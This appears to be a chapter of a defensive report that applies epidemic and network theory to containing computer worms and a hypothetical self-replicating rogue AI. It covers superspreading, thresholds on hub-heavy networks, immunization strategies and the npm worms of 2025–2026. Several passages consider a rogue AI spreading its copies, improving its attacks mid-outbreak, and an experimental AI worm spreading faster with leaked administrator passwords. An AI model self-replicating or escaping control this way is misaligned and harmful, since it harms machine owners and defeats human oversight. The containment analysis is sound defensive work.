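With k at 0.16, three of every four introductions die out, although each case infects three others on average. The outbreaks that survive grow faster, and Miller shows that their mean number of cases is the overall mean divided by the share that survive. After several rounds, a surviving outbreak at k = 0.16 is therefore, on average, about four times as large as one with Poisson spread.

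Estimates of k are much less certain than these percentages suggest. For COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* gives a k of about 0.1, which would mean about 10 percent of cases caused 80 percent of infections. *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* estimates 0.70 from 9,120 cases in China. At an R0 of 3, an introduction would die out 84 percent of the time with the first value and 42 percent with the second.

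One reason for such gaps is that many recorded transmission chains end with people who are not known to have infected anyone. Some of them infected nobody, while others infected people whom investigators never traced. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* reports that leaving out these final cases raises the estimates of k about tenfold. The median for SARS is then 0.87, which would mean that spread was only mildly uneven. Leaving out all of these cases probably goes too far, since it also discards people who really infected nobody.

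Computer worms also spread unevenly. According to *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010), half of the machines that a typical scanning worm infects never infect another, and more than 98 percent infect at most five. These figures fit a negative binomial distribution with a k of 1, but they cover the whole outbreak. Machines infected early have more time and more vulnerable targets than those infected late, so the spread would be uneven even if all the machines were identical. The figures therefore don't give a value of k for the first few cases, when chance can still end the outbreak.

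For a rogue AI, k could be small, because a copy that obtained an administrator's password might reach thousands of machines, while a copy on a home laptop might reach none.

### A large outbreak with R0 below 1

Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) is a viral disease that people probably catch from animals and only sometimes pass to each other. *The role of superspreading in Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus (MERS-CoV) transmission* (Kucharski and Althaus, 2015) estimated an R0 of 0.47 and a k of 0.26 from the sizes of clusters up to August 2013. At that R0, an outbreak averages about two cases. But in 2015, a single traveler from the Middle East started an outbreak in South Korea that caused 186 cases and 38 deaths. *Estimating and modelling the transmissibility of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome CoronaVirus* reports that one of the infected people traveled on to China and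 infected nobody there.

Kucharski and Althaus estimate a 0.04 percent chance that a single introduction leads to 150 or more cases. Superspreading makes such outbreaks more likely when R0 is well below 1, because a single case can cause dozens of others before the chain dies out. Close to the threshold, where long chains are common even without superspreading, it makes such outbreaks less likely because more chains end at the first case.

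Luck only partly explains the Korean outbreak. *Transmission characteristics of MERS and SARS in the healthcare setting* traces 30 infections to the traveler, 124 to those 30 people, 24 to the next group and one to the last. The first 30 people infected an average of about four others each. R must have been far above 1 in the affected hospitals for two rounds, even if it averaged 0.47 across all the places where MERS had appeared.

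R can also change over time, which can make its average misleading. Suppose R has an equal chance of staying at 0.5 or at 1.3 for ten rounds of infection. The average is 0.9, and at a constant 0.9 a single case would lead to an average of 0.35 cases in the tenth round. But ten rounds at 1.3 lead to an average of 13.8 cases and ten rounds at 0.5 to almost none, so the overall mean is 6.9. *Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite $R_0$ below one* (2021) derives a more general version of this effect for a spreading rate that fluctuates at random. For computers, a period of high R could begin when somebody publishes a new software flaw and last until most owners have installed the patch.

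### Repeated introductions

An extinction probability of 76 percent gives little comfort if introductions keep coming. All of n independent introductions die out with probability qⁿ, so the chance of at least one large outbreak is

1 − qⁿ

For an R0 of 3 and a k of 0.16, the probability q that a single introduction dies out is 0.762. Three introductions give a 56 percent chance of a large outbreak, ten give about 93 percent and 17 give 99 percent. The same formula applies to simultaneous introductions, so releasing an AI on ten unconnected machines at once would also give about a 93 percent chance. An outbreak is therefore most likely to die out by chance when it starts from a single accidental escape.

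These figures treat R0 and k as known. For MERS, Kucharski and Althaus instead averaged over the range of values that fitted the data. They estimated that the chance of at least one outbreak of 150 or more cases rises from 2.5 percent with 100 introductions to 9.3 percent with 2,000. If every introduction had an independent 0.04 percent chance, the figure for 2,000 would be 55 percent. The averaged estimate is lower because the true values of R0 and k are the same for every introduction, and a large outbreak is practically impossible at most of the plausible values and fairly likely at a few. A long run of introductions that die out is therefore evidence that the next one will too, as long as neither the infection nor the population changes. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith note that a disease that has caused only chains of infection that die out can begin to spread widely if vaccine coverage falls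 or the pathogen adapts. An AI that improved its attacks during a small outbreak would be an example of such adaptation.

Below the threshold, large epidemics are no longer the main concern, but the number of introductions still matters. The expected number of infected machines per year is the number of introductions multiplied by 1/(1 − R). With 50 introductions and an R of 0.9, that is 500 machines. Defenders could halve that total by preventing 25 of the introductions or by lowering R to 0.8. Without either change, there would be a 58 percent chance each year that at least one outbreak reached 100 machines, assuming the number of machines each infected machine infects follows a Poisson distribution. If R were 0.5, the expected yearly total would be 100 machines, and a single outbreak of 100 would be extremely unlikely.

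An organization can control R on its own machines more easily than it can control introductions. MERS kept returning to people because the virus persisted in animals, and vaccinating people would not have removed it there. Networks with weak defenses, or machines whose owners wanted a rogue AI to run, could be a similar source of introductions. Preventing them would then require action outside the hardened population, such as securing a powerful model's files or shutting down machines hosting its copies.

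R also doesn't measure how much harm each infection does. Two infected office laptops are a minor incident, but two infected computers that control a hospital's equipment or a power grid may be a disaster. So even where R is well below 1, the most important machines need safeguards that limit what an intruder could do with them, such as separate approval for dangerous commands and manual controls that work without the computer.

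## Why hubs lower the threshold

In the models so far, every infected host can reach every other host. Many attacks instead travel along existing connections. A saved password opens another machine, a shared folder carries an infected file to its other users, and an email goes to everyone in a contact list. Each connection is a link, and the number of links a host has is its degree. A hub is a host whose degree is far above average, such as a server that every laptop in a company logs in to. A hub is more likely than other hosts to catch an infection and can also pass it to more of them, and these two effects multiply.

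### The host at the end of a link

Suppose that nine of every ten computers on a large network have 2 links each, the tenth is a hub with 18, and the links join computers at random. The mean degree is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 18 = 3.6. Although only 10 percent of the computers are hubs, a randomly chosen link leads to a hub 50 percent of the time, because each hub has nine times as many links as any other computer.

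An infection moves along links, so it too arrives at a hub half of the time. It can leave a newly infected computer by every link except the one it came in on. Half of the arrivals therefore open up 1 further link and the other half 17, which makes an average of 9. This average is the mean excess degree, m:

m = (mean of d²)/(mean of d) − 1

Here d is a host's degree. The formula uses d² because a host with d links is d times as likely to be reached as a host with one link, and it then has d links, including the one just used. In the example, the mean of d² is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 324 = 36, so m = 36/3.6 − 1 = 9. If every computer had 4 links, the mean degree would be slightly higher, but m would be 3.

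### The threshold on a network

In 2002 Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, combined this quantity with the transmissibility T, the probability that an infection crosses a given link before the infected host is removed. If infection crosses a link at rate r and the host stays infected for a time τ, then

T = 1 − e^(−rτ)

If an infected computer transmits to a given neighbor at a rate of 0.1 a day and stays infected for 10 days, the probability T that it infects that neighbor is 63 percent. Cleaning the computer after 5 days lowers T to 39 percent.

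Every infected host after the first has m further links on average and passes the infection along a share T of them. The reproduction number is therefore T × m, and the infection is supercritical when

T × m > 1

In the example network, T has to exceed 1/9, or 11 percent. If every computer had 4 links, T would have to exceed 33 percent.

The first host is an exception, because the infection didn't reach it along a link. With T at 20 percent, a first computer chosen at random infects 0.2 × 3.6 = 0.72 others on average, while each later one infects 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. A defender who estimated R0 from randomly chosen computers would wrongly conclude that the infection would die out.

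Newman derived the threshold from percolation theory, which studies when randomly opened links connect a network. In this model, each link opens independently with probability T before the outbreak, and the outbreak infects exactly the hosts that the first infected host can reach along open links. When T × m is below 1, the open links form only small, separate clusters. At 1, they begin to join into a single cluster that covers a sizable share of the network, so the percolation threshold is also the epidemic threshold.

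The argument treats each link as an independent coin toss, but a computer that stays infected for longer attacks all its neighbors for longer, so its links tend to transmit the infection together. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* shows that accounting for this dependence changes neither the threshold nor the final size of a large epidemic.

The size of an outbreak also depends on where it starts. Below the threshold, an outbreak that starts at a host with d links has a mean size of 1 + T × d/(1 − T × m). With T at 10 percent in the example network, an outbreak averages 3 computers if it starts at an ordinary computer and 19 if it starts at a hub. At a T of 50 percent, which is above the threshold, Newman's equations give a large epidemic that infects 56 percent of the ordinary computers and 99.9 percent of the hubs.

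All this assumes that an infected hub can use its links. If each infected machine had time to attack only ten others, a hub with 10,000 links would spread the infection little more than a machine with ten. Newman found that if T falls in inverse proportion to the infected host's degree, unequal degrees make no difference to whether the infection spreads. An AI that needs an hour of computing time for each target could be close to this case, while a simple program that attacks thousands of machines at once is far from it.

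### Hardening hosts at random

If defenders perfectly harden a random share v of the hosts, the same share of an infected host's links lead to hardened ones. R becomes T × m × (1 − v), which falls to 1 at

v = 1 − 1/(T × m)

This is the simplest model's herd immunity threshold, with T × m in place of R0. At a T of 50 percent, the example network needs 78 percent coverage, compared with 33 percent if every computer had 4 links.

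*Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2000) had already derived the formula for T = 1, in a study of what share of the Internet's nodes could fail at random before the network broke into disconnected pieces. That share, 1 − 1/m, is also the share that defenders must harden at random to stop an infection that crosses every link it meets. The hubs that hold a network together when machines fail at random also keep it open to infection when defenders harden machines at random. Hardening 90 percent of hosts this way leaves one hub in ten unprotected, and a tenth of each unprotected hub's links still lead to unprotected hosts.

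### Networks where the threshold vanishes

In a scale-free network, the share of hosts with degree d is proportional to d^(−α), a pattern called a power law. When α is 2.5, hosts with 200 links are about 300 times rarer than hosts with 20, but some hosts have thousands of links.

The exponent determines whether m stays finite as the network grows. For an exponent of 2.5, hosts of degree d contribute to the mean of d in proportion to d × d^(−2.5) = d^(−1.5). These contributions shrink fast enough for the total to settle at a fixed value. Their contribution to the mean of d² is proportional to d² × d^(−2.5) = d^(−0.5), and that total keeps growing with the largest degree, D. Treating degrees as continuous and starting from a minimum of 2 gives

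(mean of d²)/(mean of d) = (√D − √2)/(1/√2 − 1/√D) = √(2D)

so m is √(2D) − 1. Cohen and colleagues estimate the largest degree as the minimum degree times N^(1/(α − 1)), where N is the number of hosts. Their estimate gives the second column of the table.

| Largest degree | Hosts in the network | m | Random coverage needed if T = 1 | If T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 350 | 13 | 92.4% | 24% |
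| 10,000 | About 350,000 | 140 | 99.3% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | About 350 million | 1,413 | 99.93% | 99.3% |

The mean degree stays between 5 and 6 throughout. Summing over whole-number degrees instead slightly lowers the coverage for T = 1, to 91.3 percent in the first row and 99.2 percent in the second.

The required coverage approaches 100 percent as the network grows, however small T is. Equivalently, the lowest T at which an infection can spread approaches zero. The same happens for every exponent between 2 and 3. For the Internet, with an exponent of about 2.5 and more than a million nodes, Cohen and colleagues calculated that over 99 percent of nodes would have to fail at random before the network fell apart. In their simulations with an exponent of 3.5, the network fell apart after about half the nodes failed.

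*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) reached the same conclusion for SIS infections, which hosts can catch again after cleaning. It simulated networks of 1,000 to 8.5 million hosts with a mean degree of 6 and an exponent of 3. The spreading rate λ was the infection rate along one link divided by the removal rate. If every host had 6 links, the basic theory would put the threshold at a λ of 1/6, or about 0.17. On the scale-free networks, the infection could persist at any spreading rate if the network was large enough.

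But at low spreading rates, the infection persisted in very few hosts. For these networks the infected share is roughly 2e^(−1/(3λ)), which is 7 percent at a λ of 0.1 and only 0.25 percent at 0.05. This could explain why computer viruses in the 1990s leveled off at a low share of machines. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined reports on 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 and found typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, although antivirus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks. The explanation fits these records, but nobody had mapped the network on which the viruses spread, and the two inferred that it resembled the Internet.

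*Immunization of complex networks* also tested random hardening, at an effective spreading rate (λ) of 0.25. Hardening about 38.5 percent of hosts eradicated the infection from a network whose hosts had similar numbers of connections. On a scale-free network with the same average number of connections, the infection declined slowly as coverage rose, and no coverage short of 100 percent was certain to end it on a large enough network. Random hardening still helps a lot there, because covering 80 percent of hosts reduces the effective spreading rate from 0.25 to 0.05, at which the infection survives in only a small fraction of machines.

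### Hubs that catch the infection again

If a hub's owner cleans it but doesn't repair it, the machines it infected can reinfect it. Consider a server with D = 10,000 links to machines that have no other links, and a spreading rate λ of 0.02. While the server is infected, so are about 2 percent of its neighbors, or 200 machines. Once its owner cleans it, those 200 together reinfect it at a rate of 200 × 0.02 = 4 times per infectious period, so it stays clean for only about a quarter of a period. At a spreading rate of 0.005, the server has only about 50 infected neighbors, which would take four infectious periods on average to reinfect it, and their owners will have cleaned most of them by then. The infection can sustain itself when λ × λD exceeds 1, so the threshold is λ = 1/√D, or 0.01 in this example.

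There is a general rule for SIS infections on any network. Write the network as a matrix with a row and a column for each host, and enter 1 where two hosts share a link and 0 elsewhere. The threshold is then approximately

λ = 1/(largest eigenvalue of the matrix)

The largest eigenvalue measures how fast influence multiplies along the links. If each host has a number that is repeatedly replaced by the sum of its neighbors' numbers, then after many rounds the numbers grow by this factor per round on average. The eigenvalue is 6 if every host has 6 links, and √D for a single hub with D otherwise unconnected neighbors, which again gives the server's threshold. According to *Structural Analysis of Viral Spreading Processes in Social and Communication Networks* (2012), a small infection dies out exponentially fast if its spreading rate is below the threshold.

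The eigenvalue rule is only a first estimate. *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks* (Cantwell and Moore, 2025) notes that nobody has solved the SIS model exactly, even for hosts arranged in a line. For a random network in which every host has 3 links, the eigenvalue rule gives a threshold of 0.33, while a better approximation that tracks pairs of neighbors gives 0.5. Here the eigenvalue rule errs on the safe side by overestimating how easily the infection spreads.

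*Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions* (Chatterjee and Durrett, 2009) proved that the threshold for SIS infections is zero even on power-law networks with exponents above 3, where m stays finite. Physicists had long believed that the threshold on these networks was positive. In a large enough network, some hubs have so many links that the infection survives around them at any spreading rate above zero. If it dies out around one hub, another can restart it. If every host starts infected, a fixed share of the network stays infected for a time that grows almost exponentially with the number of hosts.

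In *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010) used the eigenvalue rule to show that the largest hub alone sets the threshold, at about 1/√D, when the exponent is above 2.5. When the exponent is between 2 and 2.5, the threshold is the mean of d divided by the mean of d². In both cases, the threshold approaches zero as the largest degree grows.

Their simulations also showed that the result doesn't hold for SIR infections, which each host can catch only once. With an exponent of 4.5, the SIR threshold stayed near a λ of 0.31 whatever the size of the network, although the eigenvalue rule predicted 0.06 to 0.11. Once a hub's owner has repaired it, its neighbors can't reinfect it. Repairing the flaw as well as removing the intruder can therefore restore a threshold for the whole network, which wiping machines alone doesn't provide.

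### The dispute over scale-free networks

The vanishing SIR threshold depends on a power law with an exponent of 3 or less, and researchers disagree about how many real networks follow a power law. *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) tested 928 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only 4 percent met its strictest criteria, and 49 percent showed no evidence of scale-free structure. In 88 percent of cases, a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the degrees follow a bell curve, fitted at least as well as a power law. Technological networks came closer to being scale-free. Of these, 28 percent met the second-strictest criteria, including about half of the maps of connections between Internet operators.

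In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) had objected to an earlier version of this work on the grounds that real data never follow a pure power law. Using a definition based only on behavior at very high degrees, they classed 49 percent of the undirected networks they studied as power-law. Networks in this group may still have an epidemic threshold, because the definition admits exponents up to 5 and the SIR threshold remains positive for exponents above 3.

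Exponents are also hard to estimate. In *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, Wang (2026) compared two standard fitting methods on 3,440 sets of degrees. In about 10 percent of them, the methods disagreed on whether the exponent was above or below 3. Wang's fits give exponents of about 2.1 for a map of Internet operators and 2.5 for emails at the energy company Enron. The email network is the better guide to how an infection might spread, since a link between two Internet operators doesn't mean one can log in to the other's computers.

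For defenders, the dispute matters less than it seems to, because the threshold depends only on m, and m can be large without a power law. The formula for m can also be written as

m = (mean of d) − 1 + (variance of d)/(mean of d)

so any distribution with a large variance will do. The table compares four networks with a mean degree of about 6.

| Degrees | One host in 100 has more than | m | Random coverage needed if T = 1 | If T = 0.1 |
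|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hosts have 6 links | – | 5 | 80% | None |
| Log-normal, moderate spread | 37 links | 15 | 93.5% | 35% |
| Log-normal, wide spread | 64 links | 56 | 98.2% | 82% |
| Power law, exponent 2.5, at most 10,000 links | 43 links | 140 | 99.3% | 93% |

The logarithms of the degrees have a standard deviation of 1 in the second row and 1.5 in the third. For an infection that crosses every link, the wide log-normal network is almost as hard to protect as the power-law one. At a T of 10 percent, the infection can't spread if all hosts are alike, but both of these networks need more than 80 percent coverage. The power-law network needs 11 percentage points more than the log-normal one.

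Newman's example network had no very large hubs, because its power law fell off quickly above about 10 links. Its threshold was a T of 0.33, still below the 0.56 for a fully mixed population with the same average number of contacts. Broido and Clauset also accept that scale-free models can help locate an epidemic threshold when degrees are merely very unequal. They object to results that need the variance in degree to grow without limit, a pattern they didn't find when they compared small and large networks.

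### Finite, clustered and changing networks

Every real network is finite and therefore has a threshold. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, points out that, strictly speaking, the threshold vanishes only in infinite networks. This may be of little practical help, because few defenders could reach a threshold of 99.3 percent coverage by hardening machines at random.

Clustering, where a host's neighbors are also linked to each other, makes m a worse guide. Suppose that computers come in isolated groups of ten, with each computer linked to the other nine in its group. Then m is 8, and with T = 1 the formula predicts a large epidemic, yet no outbreak can infect more than ten machines. In tightly knit groups, m will often overstate the spread because it includes links to computers that the infection has already reached. Real office networks lie somewhere between isolated groups and random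 links. *Epidemics and percolation in small-world networks* derives exact thresholds for one such mixture, in which hosts have links to their near neighbors and a few random shortcuts to distant ones. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* shows that for exponents between 2 and 3, the threshold vanishes whether hubs tend to link to other hubs or to avoid them.

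Links also come and go. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, divided the Internet's operators into two halves and counted the links between them in monthly maps from 2024 to 2026. After correction for growth, the two years of maps together contained 1.5 to 1.6 times as many such links as a single map. This turnover is slow compared with an outbreak that lasts hours or days, so a recent map would still be a fair guide. Contacts through logins and emails change much faster. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras consider their SIS result of limited use for human diseases because a hub whose contacts keep changing is less likely to meet the same infected neighbors again. When contacts change quickly, the SIS threshold is again positive for exponents above 3. For exponents below 3, it still vanishes in very large networks because hubs still meet more hosts than others do, even if the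 hosts are different each time.

The network matters only to an infection that has to follow it, which a worm that tries Internet addresses at random does not.

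## Immunizing the hubs first

If defenders know which hosts are hubs, they can harden those before any others. Suppose that 99 percent of the computers on a large network have 4 links each, the other 1 percent are hubs with 200, and the links join computers at random. The infection crosses a given link with a probability T of 0.1. When protection differs by degree, the reproduction number is

R = T × (sum over all degrees of p × d(d − 1) × u)/(mean degree)

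where p is the share of hosts with degree d and u is the unprotected share of those hosts. The factor d(d − 1) again reflects both how easily a host catches the infection and how many others it can pass it to.

The mean degree is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 200 = 5.96. When no computer is protected, the ordinary computers add 0.99 × 4 × 3 = 11.88 to the sum and the hubs add 0.01 × 200 × 199 = 398. R is therefore 0.1 × 409.88/5.96, or about 6.9, and the hubs account for 97 percent of it.

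| Hardened hosts | Share of all hosts | R if T = 0.1 | R if T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.9 | 69 |
| Random hosts | 85.5% | 1.0 | 10 |
| 80% of hubs | 0.8% | 1.5 | 15 |
| 88% of hubs | 0.88% | 1.0 | 10 |
| All hubs | 1% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| All hubs and half of the others | 50.5% | 0.1 | 1.0 |

At a T of 0.1, hardening fewer than one host in 100 does as much as hardening 85 percent at random. But defenders can miss only a few hubs. With 80 percent of the hubs hardened, R is still 1.5. Imperfect protection has the same effect as missed hubs, so even if defenders harden every hub, the hardening must stop at least 88 percent of the infections that would otherwise get in.

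If the infection crosses every link, protecting the hubs isn't enough. Two-thirds of links lead to ordinary computers, each with three further links, so R is still 2.0 after defenders harden every hub. They would also have to harden half of the ordinary computers, which is still far fewer than the 98.5 percent they would need to harden if they chose computers at random. In this network, hardening the hubs alone works only while T is below about 50 percent.

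### Highest degree first

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated hardening the most connected hosts first against SIS infections, using the same two networks and the same spreading rate of 0.25 as in their test of random hardening. On the scale-free network, which random hardening could not reliably protect, the infection died out when about 16 percent of hosts were hardened. On the network whose hosts had similar numbers of links, the strategy worked no better than random hardening.

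The required coverage falls steeply as the infection weakens. For a scale-free network with an exponent of 3 and at least 3 links per host, the derived threshold for coverage is roughly e^(−2/(3λ)), where λ is the spreading rate. At a λ of 0.1, that is about one host in 800. The formula is only a rough guide, since at a λ of 0.25 it gives 7 percent, less than half the coverage needed in the simulations.

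They also tried both strategies on a 6,313-node map of the real Internet. Hardening a random 25 percent of the nodes cut the infected share by less than half, while hardening a very small share, starting with the best-connected nodes, ended lasting infections. They concluded that only a global organization could secure the right nodes, and that it was hard to see how one would operate on a network that nobody had planned.

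Immunizing the hubs first requires knowing the degree of every host. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) points out that this kind of information is what makes targeted strategies so effective, but that needing it makes them hardly feasible where people know only part of the network.

### Asking random hosts for a contact

Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003), in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, proposed acquaintance immunization, which doesn't require a map of the network. Defenders pick hosts at random and immunize a random contact of each one instead of the host itself. This method finds hubs for the same reason that infections reach them, because a random link is likely to lead to one. On a computer network, defenders could pick machines at random and immunize the machine each one last logged in to.

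In the two-class network, a third of links lead to a hub. Suppose there are 100,000 computers, including 1,000 hubs, and that T is 0.1. If defenders select 6,400 computers at random and harden one random contact of each, about 2,100 of those contacts will be hubs, or 2.1 per hub on average. About 12 percent of hubs are never chosen, which is just few enough to bring R down to 1. Defenders also harden about 4,100 ordinary computers, bringing the total to 5 percent of the network.

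| Strategy | What defenders must know | Coverage if T = 0.1 | Coverage if T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 85% | 98.5% |
| Acquaintance | One contact of each computer they ask | 5% | 42% |
| Hubs first, then others at random | The degree of every computer | 0.9% | 50% |

Acquaintance immunization needs less coverage than the hubs-first strategy when T is 1. Both strategies then protect practically all hubs, so the difference depends on how defenders choose among the ordinary computers. Under acquaintance immunization, each computer they ask gets a hardened neighbor, which distributes the hardened computers more evenly than random choice would.

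Cohen and colleagues also considered hardening only computers named by at least two others. In the two-class network with T at 0.1, defenders would have to query roughly 11,000 computers but would harden only about 1,100, because ordinary computers are seldom named twice.

For scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, Cohen and colleagues found that acquaintance immunization lowers the immunization threshold from nearly 100 percent to about 25 percent, even when the infection crosses every link. They expected people to manipulate this method less than one that relies on their own estimates of how many contacts they have. In *Improving immunization strategies*, Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007) put the typical requirement for acquaintance immunization at 20 to 25 percent and proposed a refinement that also uses only local information but is practically as efficient as targeting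 by degree.

### The smallest set that breaks the network apart

Hardening hosts in order of degree isn't the best possible strategy. Hubs often link to one another, so protecting a second hub in the same group may block routes that the first already blocks. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, instead looked for the smallest set of hosts whose removal breaks a network into small pieces. Finding the exact set is computationally infeasible for large networks, so they developed an approximation. Each host gets a score:

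score = (d − 1) × (sum of (d′ − 1) over the hosts a fixed number of steps away)

Here d is the host's own degree and d′ is the degree of each host at that distance. Defenders remove the host with the highest score, recalculate the scores and repeat.

At a distance of one step, a server whose 50 neighbors have no other links scores 49 × 50 × 0 = 0. A computer with only 3 links, each to a hub with 50 links, scores 2 × 3 × 49 = 294. It joins three large groups that would otherwise be separate, but a ranking by degree would put it far down the list.

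Morone and Makse estimated that breaking up a random network with a mean degree of 3.5 requires immunizing at least about 19 percent of hosts. When the best simple rankings were used to choose the same share of hosts, 50 to 60 percent of the network stayed connected. Morone and Makse also tested their method on the phone contacts of 14 million people in Mexico. It needed half a million fewer immunizations than the best simple ranking, or about 35 percent fewer, which implies a total of roughly 0.9 million instead of 1.4 million.

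These figures are for an infection that crosses every link, so they overstate the coverage needed against a weaker one. They also depend on defenders having a complete map of the network and acting before the outbreak. In a simulation that began with 10 percent of hosts infected, all the sensible strategies performed about equally well. Some networks are hard to protect even with a better ranking. Morone and Makse calculated that if every host has at least 3 links, defenders who harden by degree must protect 40 to 50 percent of even a scale-free network.

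### Action by the largest internet providers

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, many of them internet providers. Hofmeyr, Moore and colleagues (2012) simulated 10,000 such networks in *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware*, with about 10 percent of machines infected on average. A network that took action removed 20 percent of the malicious traffic it handled, either by cleaning up its customers' machines or by filtering traffic.

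Coordinated action by the 20 largest networks, 0.2 percent of the total, reduced malicious traffic more than uncoordinated action by 3,000 randomly chosen networks, or 30 percent. The largest networks carried up to a million times as much traffic as the smallest, including much that was only passing through. Filtering this passing traffic and their own incoming traffic reduced malicious traffic 2.7 times as much as cleaning up their own customers did.

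Providers also have more incentive to filter incoming traffic than to clean up infected customers. Filtering benefits their own customers most, while cleanup mostly benefits people on other networks. Cleanup also costs money, and one medium-sized provider reported spending 1 to 2 percent of its revenue on security support calls.

Malicious traffic fell by 30 percent when all 20 took part, 27 percent when 80 percent did, and 21 percent when 60 percent did. Hofmeyr and colleagues estimated that the large US providers made up at least three-quarters of the largest networks, so a single country could have achieved most of the effect at the time.

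The model kept the number of infected machines constant, so it measures malicious traffic, not whether an infection would die out. If new infections fell in proportion to the traffic, a 30 percent reduction would bring R below 1 only if R started below about 1.4. Filters would have to catch far more than 20 percent of malicious traffic to stop a fast-spreading worm. They would do little against a worm that used stolen passwords, because its logins would look legitimate.

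### Hubs made of trust

Many of the most important hubs in computing have few unusual cables or connections. What makes them hubs is that other machines accept their instructions or run their code:

- An identity provider logs employees in to all of a company's applications, so an intruder who controls it can open all of them.
- A managed-service firm runs the computers of many other companies and has administrator access to them.
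- A cloud platform's management account can change or copy every machine that a customer rents there.
- A package registry distributes code that programmers build into their own software, and each maintainer (a person with the right to publish new versions of a package) can send code to everyone who uses it.

Stolen credentials can turn an ordinary machine into a hub. In one test of their AI worm, Guan and colleagues accidentally included the test network's administrator passwords, and the worm's copies shared them and spread much faster. If an AI needs powerful chips to run, the machines that have them may also be hubs.

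The best-documented of these hubs are on npm, the main package registry for the programming language JavaScript. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) mapped its 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers as of April 2018. Packages build on other packages, so installing an average one meant trusting about 80 others and 40 maintainers. Any of these packages could run a script on the user's machine during installation. More than 130,000 other packages depended, directly or indirectly, on each of the five most influential ones.

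Influence was even more concentrated among maintainers. Twenty accounts, one in 10,000, together reached more than half of all packages. The number of accounts that each reached more than 10,000 packages had grown from 59 in 2015 to 391.

Zimmermann and colleagues then simulated training and vetting the most influential maintainers first, assuming that a vetted maintainer was no longer a risk. Vetting about 140 maintainers halved the number of unvetted maintainers behind an average package. Vetting about 600, or 0.3 percent of the total, reduced that number from 40 to below five. The assumption is optimistic, because attackers can still steal the login tokens of well-trained people.

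These figures describe how far one poisoned package could reach, which is different from how far a worm would spread. Code on npm flows from maintainers to users, and most users publish nothing, so an infection that reaches them goes no further. For one-way links, d(d − 1) in the formula for R becomes the number of links in multiplied by the number of links out. A maintainer whose code reaches 100,000 packages adds little to R if their own machine rarely installs other people's code. Popular packages relied on about 20 maintainers, half the average, so the accounts with the most links out may have somewhat fewer links in. But if an attacker takes over such an account directly, the number of links in no longer matters.

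### The npm worms of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began to spread through npm. The Record's *CISA urges orgs to review software after 'Shai-Hulud' supply chain compromise* reports that GitHub, which runs npm, traced it to a single maintainer's account. When a programmer installed an infected package, a script searched the machine for passwords and access tokens. If the script found a token for publishing on npm, the worm added itself to that programmer's packages, and the users of those packages became the next targets. The worm compromised more than 500 packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025).

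The registry was also the place to stop the worm. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) describes how the company removed the infected packages and blocked new uploads containing known traces of the worm. This cut off one of the worm's main routes without anyone having to clean thousands of machines first.

The containment lasted only until a second version appeared in November. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a count of 796 packages with more than 20 million downloads a week, and notes that the worm needed no central server to direct it. Those packages may have come from fewer than 200 maintainer accounts, based on the 2018 average of about 4.5 packages per maintainer.

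Since June 2026, GitHub has blocked influential npm accounts, the hubs of the network, from publishing for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code, either of which can be a sign of a takeover. It also introduced an optional second approval before a new version goes public.

In August 2026, attackers spread a variant called ChainDrop by taking over a maintainer's account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, instead of the npm account (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). They changed the source code there, and the project's normal release process published the poisoned versions with a valid signature, which correctly showed where the packages came from.

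Muncaster reports more than 430 compromised packages with two billion installs a month, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gives a higher count. Four of the packages Muncaster counts, including the one where the attack began, account for roughly 1.7 billion of those installs. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so far fewer machines were affected, but the concentration shows how much depended on a few accounts.

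### Why hubs are hard to protect

Attackers also know the value of hubs. *NPM supply chain attack*, an advisory from Singapore's communications regulator, IMDA, describes a September 2025 phishing campaign against maintainers whose packages were downloaded more than 2.6 billion times a week. A defense that works on ordinary machines may therefore fail on hubs, which face more attempts from more determined attackers.

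Losing a single hub needn't restart an epidemic. In the two-class network with T at 0.1, an attacker who breaks into one hub while the rest stay secure infects about 18 computers on average, including the hub. But if all the hubs run the same software and an attacker finds a new flaw in it, they all lose their protection at once and R rises from 0.2 back to 6.9. Hubs that run different software are less likely to fail at the same time.

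Isolating a hub during an outbreak is also far more disruptive than disconnecting an infected laptop. Closing npm, for example, would interrupt software development around the world. Checking every package on npm is difficult too. According to GitHub, people publish more than 30,000 packages there each day, and hundreds contain malicious code. Wrongly blocking even 1 percent of the packages would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

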